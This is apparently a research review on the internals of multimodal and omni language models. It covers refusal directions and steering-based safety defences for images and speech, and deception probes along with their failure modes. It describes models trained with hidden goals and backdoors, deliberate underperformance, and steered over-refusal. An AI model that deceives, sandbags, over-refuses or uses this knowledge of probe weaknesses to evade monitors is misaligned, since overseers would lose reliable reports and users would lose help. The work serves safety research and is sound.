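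An and colleagues also measured whether answers follow the picture, the sound or the accompanying text. Across four models, the average shares were 57% for the picture, 24% for the sound and 20% for the text. When the models described the sound while answering, its share rose to 42%. Adding a separate description of the picture raised the picture's share to 67%. Descriptions may therefore work partly by repeating one source, which gives it more influence whether or not the models had trouble using it before.

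### The same question as a sound and as an image

Models can also give inconsistent answers when picture and sound don't compete. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4 E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on each question twice, once with a recording and once with an equivalent image, keeping the same four answer options. Depending on the model, the two answers differed for 23–61% of 1,350 items in one group of tasks and for 54–70% of 465 items about spatial relations.

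The researchers trained a probe to predict the model's chosen letter from the activation at the position where it answers. The probe's weights define three directions, which they call the Answer Subspace. They removed these directions from the activations and trained a second probe to predict whether the answers to the recording and the image would differ. It scored 66–73% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Most of the information lay in two directions.

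The largest push to activations along those two directions changed at most 6 of 100 answers, while an equally scaled push in the Answer Subspace changed 89–100. Information that predicts disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily cause it. Cho and Park note that the two directions may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous an item is. The second probe also needs activations from both runs, so it can't be used to warn someone who has only the recording.

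They then tried to create disagreement. Among items with matching answers, pushing only one modality's activations in the Answer Subspace produced different answers in 77–100% of cases, compared with 5–25% when both modalities were pushed. The design nearly guarantees this result, because moving one answer towards another letter separates it from an answer that stays the same. The push was also 40 times the normal spread of the activations along those directions, and with small pushes the difference disappeared or reversed. The experiment shows how disagreement can be produced but gives little evidence about why it arises naturally.

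### Common ground and shared models

The five studies agree most clearly that information can be present in a model, or even receive attention, without affecting the answer. In the April study, the unused information was the names of sounds. In the experiments with animals, it was the link between a correctly identified word and its speaker. In all of these cases, the model failed to use evidence rather than misreporting it.

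The studies agree less on whether the picture usually outweighs the sound. The mismatched soundtracks and the preference measurements both suggest that it does, but Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that models draw on the sound when a question depends on it. The studies also differ on which layers are involved. The multiple-choice experiments place the transfer of sound and picture information in the middle layers, and only the captioning experiments found a strong direct influence in the last layers.

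All five studies use Qwen2.5-Omni, and some conclusions come from it alone, including that separate images and recordings follow parallel routes and that late attention to the video is mostly irrelevant. The single route through the question also appeared in Video-SALMONN2 Plus, and the interference from the picture appeared in two models outside the Qwen-Omni series. The benefit of descriptions has the broadest support, since it extends to Gemma.

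According to An and colleagues, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and the larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni are both built around the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Similar results on interference from the picture in MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen2.5-Omni are therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than similar results in unrelated models would be.

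## Do safety signals found with text also work on images and sound?

The omni models in the previous section often detected a sound without using it in their answers, and a similar failure can affect safety. Developers mostly use text to train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a written request may comply when part of the request is in a picture. Researchers have tested whether the internal signal for refusal in text also works for images and speech, and whether strengthening it makes models safer.

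### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified this signal in 13 text models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over harmful instructions, which the models nearly always refused, and over harmless ones, which they usually answered. The refusal direction is the difference:

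r = mean activation on refused requests − mean activation on answered requests

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the means are (3, 1) for refused requests and (0, −3) for answered ones. Then r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation h onto this direction is h · r̂, which is 2.6 for the first mean and −2.4 for the second. The direction works as a detector because the projection of a new request shows which group it resembles. A new request with activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, so it resembles the refused requests, while one with activation (1, −2) has a projection of −1.0 and resembles the answered ones.

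To steer the model, researchers add r to its activations. In the example, this moves the average answered request from (0, −3) to (3, 1), so it looks like the average refused request. When Arditi and colleagues did this, models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether such a direction carries over to images. They computed it from 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions, then asked VLMs to caption safe and unsafe images while steering with

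h′ = h + α (h · r̂) r̂

where α sets the strength. A positive projection becomes more positive and a negative one more negative, so the method amplifies whichever way the model already leans. In most layers of the first three models they tested, steering led to more refusals of unsafe images than of safe ones. The direction from text therefore does carry over, but the steered models also refused many safe images. At layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, they refused 96.4% of them.

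### Why safe images resemble refused requests

D'Incà and colleagues attribute these mistaken refusals to a component shared by the activations of all inputs that contain an image. This component points partly along the refusal direction. In the two-number example, suppose every image adds (3, 2). The activation for a safe photograph then moves from (1, −2) to (4, 0), and its projection onto the refusal direction rises from −1.0 to 2.4. Steering then pushes it further towards refusal.

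The researchers estimate the shared component by averaging activations over images with random colours and no recognisable content. They subtract this average from the activation for each real image, a step called centring. In the example, this returns the photograph's activation to (1, −2). Centring needs no harmful images, and eight random-colour images worked nearly as well as 128.

They measure the benefit with a separation score, which is the average cosine similarity between unsafe images and the refusal direction minus the same average for safe images. The score was close to zero before centring and rose afterwards, but the rise exaggerates what centring achieves. Suppose an unsafe photograph would be at (2, 1) without the image component, which moves it to (5, 3). Its projection onto the refusal direction is then 5.4, which is 3.0 higher than the safe photograph's. After centring,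 the projections are 2.0 and −1.0, so the gap is still 3.0. The separation score still rises from 0.33 to 1.34, because cosine similarity divides by the length of each activation and centring shortens the activations by removing the shared component.

Centring therefore corrects the zero point without adding information about safety. For detection alone, a separate threshold for images would have the same effect. Other detectors trained on text, including the deception probes in the next section, could need a similar correction.

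The displacement also shows that an input can lie far along the refusal direction without the model refusing it. At the layer the researchers examined in Gemma, safe images projected strongly towards refusal, but the unsteered model refused only 0.1% of them.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that images and other non-text inputs also narrow the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the text direction. Larger shifts were associated with narrower gaps and more harmful answers. Subtracting a constant can't widen the gap at the same layer, but it can change what later layers compute. Counteracting the shift restored some of the models' ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs.

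### Results for five models

MARS, the full method of D'Incà and colleagues, steers only when the centred projection is positive. It also limits how strongly it steers and chooses one layer for each model, without using any harmful images. The table gives the percentages of safe and unsafe images refused, in that order.

| Model | No steering | MARS without centring | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
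| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Centring was essential for Molmo2 and InternVL, which refused most safe images without it. In the two Qwen models, it prevented more correct refusals than mistaken ones, so whether it helps there depends on how serious each kind of error is. Even with the full method, the models captioned 22% to 57% of the unsafe images.

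Steering barely changed four of the models' accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. In Qwen3.5, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, a large loss for a safety measure. The text direction also increased refusals of harmful requests about videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL.

The method can help even if a model doesn't refuse reliably in text. LLaVA-1.5 refused only a third of the harmful written instructions, but the direction computed from those refusals raised its refusal rate on unsafe images by 28 percentage points. For displaced inputs, *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) uses a separate direction for each input, from its own activation to the average for unsafe text, rather than one fixed direction.

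### Requests that only the picture makes harmful

Some questions look harmless until a picture shows what they refer to. Sometimes the picture is also harmless by itself, and only the combination is harmful. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the resulting loss of safety "cross-modal safety drift" in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In their pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text and to 53.3% when it was in the image.

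In a review of 200 of the model's unsafe responses, 37% ignored the risky element of the picture. The other 63% took it into account but raised no safety concern, so most failures don't come from poor perception. Even the 37% may include cases in which the model registered the risk internally.

The researchers then looked for "refusal layers", where adding a refusal direction to harmless inputs has a particularly large effect on the model's tendency to refuse. These were mainly layers 19–30 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layers 20–48 in Gemma-3-12B. In these layers, they compared the activations for pairs of requests with the same unsafe image and intent, one worded explicitly and the other innocuously. The activations in each pair were close along an axis for general meaning but far apart along the refusal axis. The wording must have caused the difference, because the image and intent were the same.

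Xiao and colleagues suggest that the refusal layers pay too little attention to the risky parts of the picture. They used LatentLens to find visual tokens with a harmful meaning. These tokens received 2.98% of the attention to the image, while harmful words in explicit requests received 16.23% of the attention to the text. The comparison is weak evidence because an image has hundreds of tokens and a short question may have twenty, so each visual token would usually get a smaller share. The models also refused the explicit requests but failed to refuse the others. Comparing refused and answered requests with the same type of image would be more informative.

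Steering gives better evidence that the models can use the signal from text. The researchers subtracted the average activation for cross-modal failures from the average for explicit requests that the models refused. Adding this difference to the activations for the failures made refusal more likely, but at most layers it also made the models more likely to refuse harmless inputs. The effect was more selective at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma, just before the refusal layers. One explanation is that adding the difference at these layers makes the model assess the risk, while adding it later simply produces a refusal. Adding the difference also increased attention to the risky visual tokens, which supports this explanation.

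The SRT defence trains this direction to keep its effect on risky inputs and reduce its effect on harmless ones, without changing the model. SIUO, a benchmark in which the text and image are each harmless alone, is the fairest test because none of its examples were used in training. Unsafe responses on SIUO fell from 46.7% to 19.8% in Qwen3-VL and from 68.9% to 23.4% in Gemma. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% in Qwen3-VL, so the model wasn't just refusing more.

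Scores on two general benchmarks, MME and L-Bench, fell by little more than 1% in these two models. Scores on a third, MM-Vet, also fell little, but that is weaker evidence because the researchers had used all of its questions as the harmless training examples. Unlike MARS, SRT also needs examples of risky image-text combinations, so its results don't show that text alone would be enough.

### Refusing because the picture doesn't show the answer

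A model may also refuse because it lacks evidence, as when a user asks where a bus is going but the photograph doesn't show its destination. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three VLMs on 900 harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. Using a separate set of such questions, they took a model's average activation on those it refused and subtracted its average on those it tried to answer. The resulting direction can't simply separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because none of the questions were harmful.

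They added the direction to each model under seven sets of instructions, and refusals rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. In the two conditions where they tested controls, neither a random direction nor one computed from shuffled labels clearly increased refusals. A language model classified the reasons given, and 43% to 82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence. At most 1.1% of responses changed from an answer to a safety refusal. The steered models also refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, whereas Molmo2 refused nearly every safe image when D'Incà and colleagues steered it without centring.

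This suggests that refusal has more than one internal cause, but Suresh and colleagues didn't compare their direction with a safety direction in the same model. They also caution that their direction isn't a universal signal of visual uncertainty. For instance, it turned 2.0–4.9% of responses from refusals into answers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions computed from 11 sets of text requests that called for different kinds of refusal. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and safety refusals formed a separate group from refusals due to missing information or abilities. When the researchers removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the second group. Yet adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and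 harmless requests. Different causes therefore seem to lead to a common response, and steering can trigger that response whether or not the model has detected a danger.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that in text models, one direction is enough to describe refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but the directions for mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary from task to task.

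A model can also refuse more often without getting better at recognizing when evidence is missing. In experiments by Suresh and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised refusal rates from 14–35% to 88–95%, but up to 31% of one model's responses mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer.

### The same test with speech

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used a synthetic voice to read out 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects. They measured the model's initial lean towards refusal with

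G = log(probability of a refusal opening) − log(probability of a compliant opening)

where typical openings are "I'm" (as in "I'm sorry") and "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, they computed one refusal direction from the recordings and another from the same requests as text, then compared how strongly interventions on each changed G. For spoken requests, the text direction had 99% of the effect of the speech direction. For written requests, the speech direction had 73% of the effect of the text direction. The cosine similarity between them was 0.76. Adding the speech direction to harmless spoken requests raised G by 7.24, which multiplies the odds of a refusal opening by about 1,400.

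In all five audio-language models tested, the largest effects were in the middle and late layers of the language model. Directions tested at the point where audio enters the language model had little effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable at every language-model layer tested (AUROC of at least 0.997), including layer 8, where intervening barely changed G.

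Every recording was a word-for-word reading of a text, so the models may have formed an internal transcript and processed it like a written request. Also, only the harmless requests followed templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, its effect fell by three quarters. G covers only the first token, and the full response was often still a refusal after that token changed, especially in two of the other models.

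*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the Lin team behind the 2025 survey) reports that steering with directions computed from speech made Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio less safe. The first direction ran from harmful to harmless requests. This is the reverse of the refusal direction, so based on the text experiments, we would expect fewer refusals. The second ran from harmful requests the models answered to harmful requests they refused. It should have increased refusals, but harmful answers became more common on most of the tests. The second result is therefore better evidence that directions from speech can fail.

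A direction derived from text worked in the same models. Lin and colleagues kept the recording fixed, added a sentence of refusal to the written prompt and measured how the activations changed. To avoid mistaken refusals, they then removed the part of this change that lay along the main directions of variation among harmless spoken requests. On one test, the rate of harmful answers fell from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. They also averaged the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. This average rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio.

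*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports a refusal direction common to all modalities in omni models, although the refusal signal shrinks in the middle layers. Adjusting its strength for each input raised refusals of harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%.

The two speech studies test harm that a transcript would reveal. No study seems to test harm conveyed only by tone of voice or by sounds without words, so it is unknown whether a refusal direction found with text would respond to it.

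## How well do internal lie detectors work in text models?

Detecting a lie is harder than using a refusal direction to predict how a model will treat a request, because a lie detector must show whether the model's reply contradicts what the model represents as true. Most of the evidence on lie detectors comes from text, and a detector for images or sound that used the same methods would have the same weaknesses.

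### Mistakes, lies and strategic deception

A lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. By this definition, a model that always says the capital of Australia is Sydney is mistaken, while a model that normally answers "Canberra" but says "Sydney" after an instruction to mislead the user is lying.

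*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a safety test to make its release more likely. Strategic deception doesn't require a lie, since a true statement can also mislead. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it, and the model lies about the goal only if it denies having it.

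### How to train a deception probe

Many deception probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Write pairs of conversations in which the model gives the same true reply, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale." In one conversation the user has asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information.
2. Collect the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five.
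3. Train a linear classifier to tell which instruction came first.

The two replies are identical, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changes the activations. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), leaving out the last tokens also stops the probe from relying on whether the finished sentence is true. Neither reply is actually a lie, so the method assumes that real lies change the activations in the same way as an instruction to be dishonest.

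The score of a new reply is

score = average over the reply's tokens of (w · h + b)

where h is the activation at a token, and w and b are the classifier's learned weights and offset. Researchers usually set the alarm threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary, harmless instructions exceed it.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reproduced this probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on scenarios in which the model plays characters with a reason to either deceive or tell the truth. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies at the 1% threshold.

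The catch rate is less certain than the AUROC because it depends on the threshold. The original researchers reported 96% on the same scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the original code set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, their own version of the probe caught 73.2%.

A threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies can also flag far more than 1% of honest replies in other settings. When Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on text, it caught 90.1% of the deceptive role-playing replies but had an AUROC of only 0.817. Because a probe's AUROC can't be lower than its catch rate multiplied by the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, this probe must have flagged at least 9% of the honest role-playing replies.

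### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a genuine false-alarm rate of 1% is high when deception is rare. If a share p of all replies is deceptive, the share of alarms that are right is

p × catch rate / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

If one in 10,000 replies were deceptive, the Llama probe would catch about 87 of the 100 deceptive replies in a million, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 0.86% of its alarms would be correct, and catching every deceptive reply would raise this only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,500.

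The probe could still be useful as a first filter, because people who checked only the flagged replies would read 1% of all replies and find 87% of the deceptive ones. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 43% of the replies that both flagged would be deceptive. Detectors trained on similar data would probably share many mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

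A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception when the false-alarm rate must be low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Google's Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore depends on how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the text, which may differ from what Gemini represented during the runs.

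Detectors often perform much worse on data unlike their training data. On such data, the five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.57–0.72 and caught 2–8% of the deception at a 1% false-alarm rate. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds using each dataset's own honest answers, which avoids the problem with ordinary replies. At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models.

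### Models trained to hide a goal

The role-playing characters deceive because the prompt gives them a reason to. A goal that a model acquired in training would be more worrying, because the conversation might not reveal it. Cooney and colleagues created 13 test models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One model assumes that every user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French. If asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

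The probe trained on pairs of instructions did badly on these models. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it passes) was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. On prompted lies, it was 0.85. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold. The balanced accuracy of another probe, trained on activations at the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

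In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported much better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, in most of which a model answers a question and then says whether its answer was truthful, and trained their probes on about 153,000 of them. Their main probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at once. They asked each model about goals it had and goals it didn't have, and kept the replies in which it denied them. They then removed the model's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

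score = probe output after "Yes." − probe output after "No."

The researchers supplied both answers themselves. The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that raises both outputs equally.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that make assumptions about the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model that deliberately does badly at maths in English. In another comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones. The conversations had the same form, so a monitor with access only to the text could not have told them apart.

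The probe wasn't clearly better than comparing how likely the model is to answer "No" and "Yes" to the question about truthfulness. This simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Casademunt and colleagues found something similar in Qwen models that give false answers on topics censored in China. Asking the same model to classify its answers worked almost as well as asking an uncensored one, and the probes did no better. A probe might have a larger advantage on a model that had also learned to deceive when asked about its truthfulness.

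A probe can also miss lies about a goal that is inactive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but to behave normally with free users. When the model falsely denied having this goal, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users, at a 2% false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that with free users the model takes on a different persona that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, auditors would have to find the conditions that activate the goal before they could detect the lie.

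### When does a false reply count as a lie?

Every figure so far depends on correct labels, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Strategic deception would require it to act on a belief about how the user will respond. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what the model can infer about the user and see whether its behaviour adapts.

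Prompts can also make it hard to tell whether a false answer is a lie. In one honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who must tell the US president whether the facility they guard is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely but also described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept to this identity so firmly that they think the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen would be sincere.

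Cooney and colleagues found signs of wrong labels in a test from Liars' Bench, a widely used benchmark. The test counts a wrong answer to a hazardous question as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. An AI checker disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies. The checker also makes mistakes, but the difference suggests that some of the "lies" are correct answers to questions with a wrong answer key.

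One response is to look for statements that are false according to information available to the model, without trying to establish its motives. Hollinsworth and colleagues label most of their training data this way. If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model writes that it passed, the transcript is enough to label the statement false. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but point out that it still requires assumptions about the model's beliefs, particularly in role-play.

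Another response is to use the model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning showed that the model knew about its hidden behaviour. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes lies the model tells without writing down its reasons. Hollinsworth and colleagues filtered their hidden-goal tests in a similar way, so their high scores may not extend to such lies, even though the probe never received the reasoning.

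It is hard to tell whether the maths model's low score comes from a bad detector or a bad label. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when someone only asks about it. When they included an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but if researchers can always blame a low score on the label, the test cannot show that the probe is wrong.

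### One probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens used. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. Across ten deception datasets, probes trained with the usual instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.721 for the best single alternative. When they chose the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, the average was 0.797. On one dataset, a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

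The researchers conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them most and use a probe trained for it. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because they picked each probe after seeing its results on the test data. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a probe matched to the kind of deception often beats the usual one when that kind is known in advance, but a developer may not know what kind to expect.

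Activations seem to contain the information needed to detect lies, but a probe trained on general examples may not work on every kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained a linear probe on general examples of honesty and deception in Mistral Small 3.1. At the deeper of two layers, its AUROC was 0.84 on games in which the model must convince a user of something false, but 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing hazardous information. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie reached 0.75–1.00. SAE features worked about as well as ordinary activations, so they didn't solve the problem.

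False denials of knowledge are hard for lie detectors to catch because an honest model may use the same words. Al Zami and colleagues found the reply "I do not know the answer." 190 times in their data from Llama 3.3 70B, including 78 lies and 112 honest answers. To isolate what the model knows, they wrote this kind of denial into its replies to easy questions and to questions that nobody can answer, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth.

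More varied training data may reduce the need for separate probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues combined 28 kinds of data, and their probes were still improving at detecting sabotage by AI agents when the training set reached its full size.

### Role-play and obedience

According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the opposite error, in which a probe accepts false statements because they suit the character the model is playing. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false answer can harm a user whatever caused it. Smith and colleagues would not necessarily call such a statement deceptive, so the two groups might disagree about whether a probe should flag a flat-earther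 character's false claims.

The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models, which played characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician or answered as themselves. At first, the false answers came with a prompt describing the character and the true ones with an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. They then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. In a separate test of obedience, the model had to put its answer in square brackets. Only the wrong answer followed this instruction, as in "[11]" and "(13)" for 7 + 6. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where higher scores mean better recognition of the true answer.

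| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes seem to have learned partly to detect disobedience. Their training often pairs honesty with following instructions, since models learn to do both. The new probe's training data include questions where the model is told to give the wrong answer, so that telling the truth means disobeying.

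The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training to achieve that. Its scores on the characters are better evidence, since its training data contained only simple facts. But other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The experiments cover only single questions, while models may gradually slip into other personas during long conversations.

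### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, appears in its input. It may have no belief that contradicts its output, so a lie detector may have nothing to detect. Two studies instead used SAEs to look for changes a backdoor makes to a model's activations.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then ran the original and altered models on the same inputs and trained an SAE on the difference:

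Δa = a_altered − a_original

The best feature counted as active only on prompts that contained the trigger, but on just 25% of those prompts. No feature could have exceeded 25%, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where its activation was highest, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, almost completely failed to isolate the trigger.

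Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that different backdoors share. They ran an existing SAE on clean and altered versions of Qwen3-8B and calculated how much each feature's average activation differed on prompts with the trigger. Five features were among the ten largest changes for at least two of three backdoors.

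The researchers then changed these features in models with four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. It also reduced the success rate by 81% for a backdoor that makes the model give dangerous advice to users from a certain country. Amplifying a different feature produced such advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger, so the features influence the behaviour as well as indicate it. The effects were weaker on a backdoor made by editing the model's weights, where suppressing any one feature reduced the success rate by at most 42%.

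Both methods need a clean copy of the model to find the features, and both use prompts known to contain the trigger. Someone checking a downloaded model may have neither. Mahmoud and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training a classifier on the features from one known backdoor. The classifier could recognise triggered prompts for backdoors it had not been trained on. But it can detect a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it can't show that a model is free of backdoors.

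## Can internal readings show that a model is misreporting what it sees or hears?

Suppose a warehouse camera shows three pallets and a VLM reports five. In the text experiments, researchers could often check that a model knew the right answer by asking again without any pressure to lie. With a picture, they must first find out whether the model registered the three pallets at all. A wrong report has at least four possible causes, and they can produce the same output:

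| Cause | Internal evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model didn't perceive the number | Probes can't recover "three" at any layer, although they can recover the count for pictures that the model describes correctly |
| It perceived the number but didn't use it | Probes recover "three", but changing this information doesn't change the answer |
| It said what the user wanted | The information affects the answer when the user has no stated opinion, and loses its effect when the user suggests "five" |
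| It misreported for an aim | The information affects the answer in neutral conditions, the model represents "five" as false, and the report changes with what the model stands to gain |

The last two are the hardest to separate, because in both cases the model has the right answer available but gives a different one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the user's opinion and the model's incentive independently.

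### Perceived but not used

Most of the evidence so far concerns the second cause, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, asked three VLMs whether certain objects were in a photograph. In 68–91% of the errors, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at some middle layer. But the middle layers showed the correct answer in at least 95% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", and in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern, even if they encoded nothing about the object.

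This would also explain why patching had almost no effect. Zhang copied middle-layer activations from questions with the opposite answer, one position at a time, and this corrected at most one error in 50 at any layer and position.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a test with nine possible answers, which is harder to pass by default. Its pictures show a different number of something than the familiar one. When Qwen models answered with the familiar number, probes at a middle layer still assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model.

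Patching a single position can also miss information that a model uses. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and copied in activations from a run with an ordinary yellow banana. Copying them at every position changed 60–84% of the outputs from the colour in the picture to the usual one, while copying only the last position changed 0–1%. Nearly all of the effect came from the visual tokens. The answer therefore depends on information spread over many positions. But replacing all of it amounts to showing the model a different picture, so this experiment doesn't explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when the banana is blue.

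### Answers that don't need the picture

A model can also give the right answer without using the picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) introduced the term "mirage" for this behaviour after testing four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about images with the images removed. The models often described an image anyway and reasoned from it, and they kept more than half of their usual accuracy.

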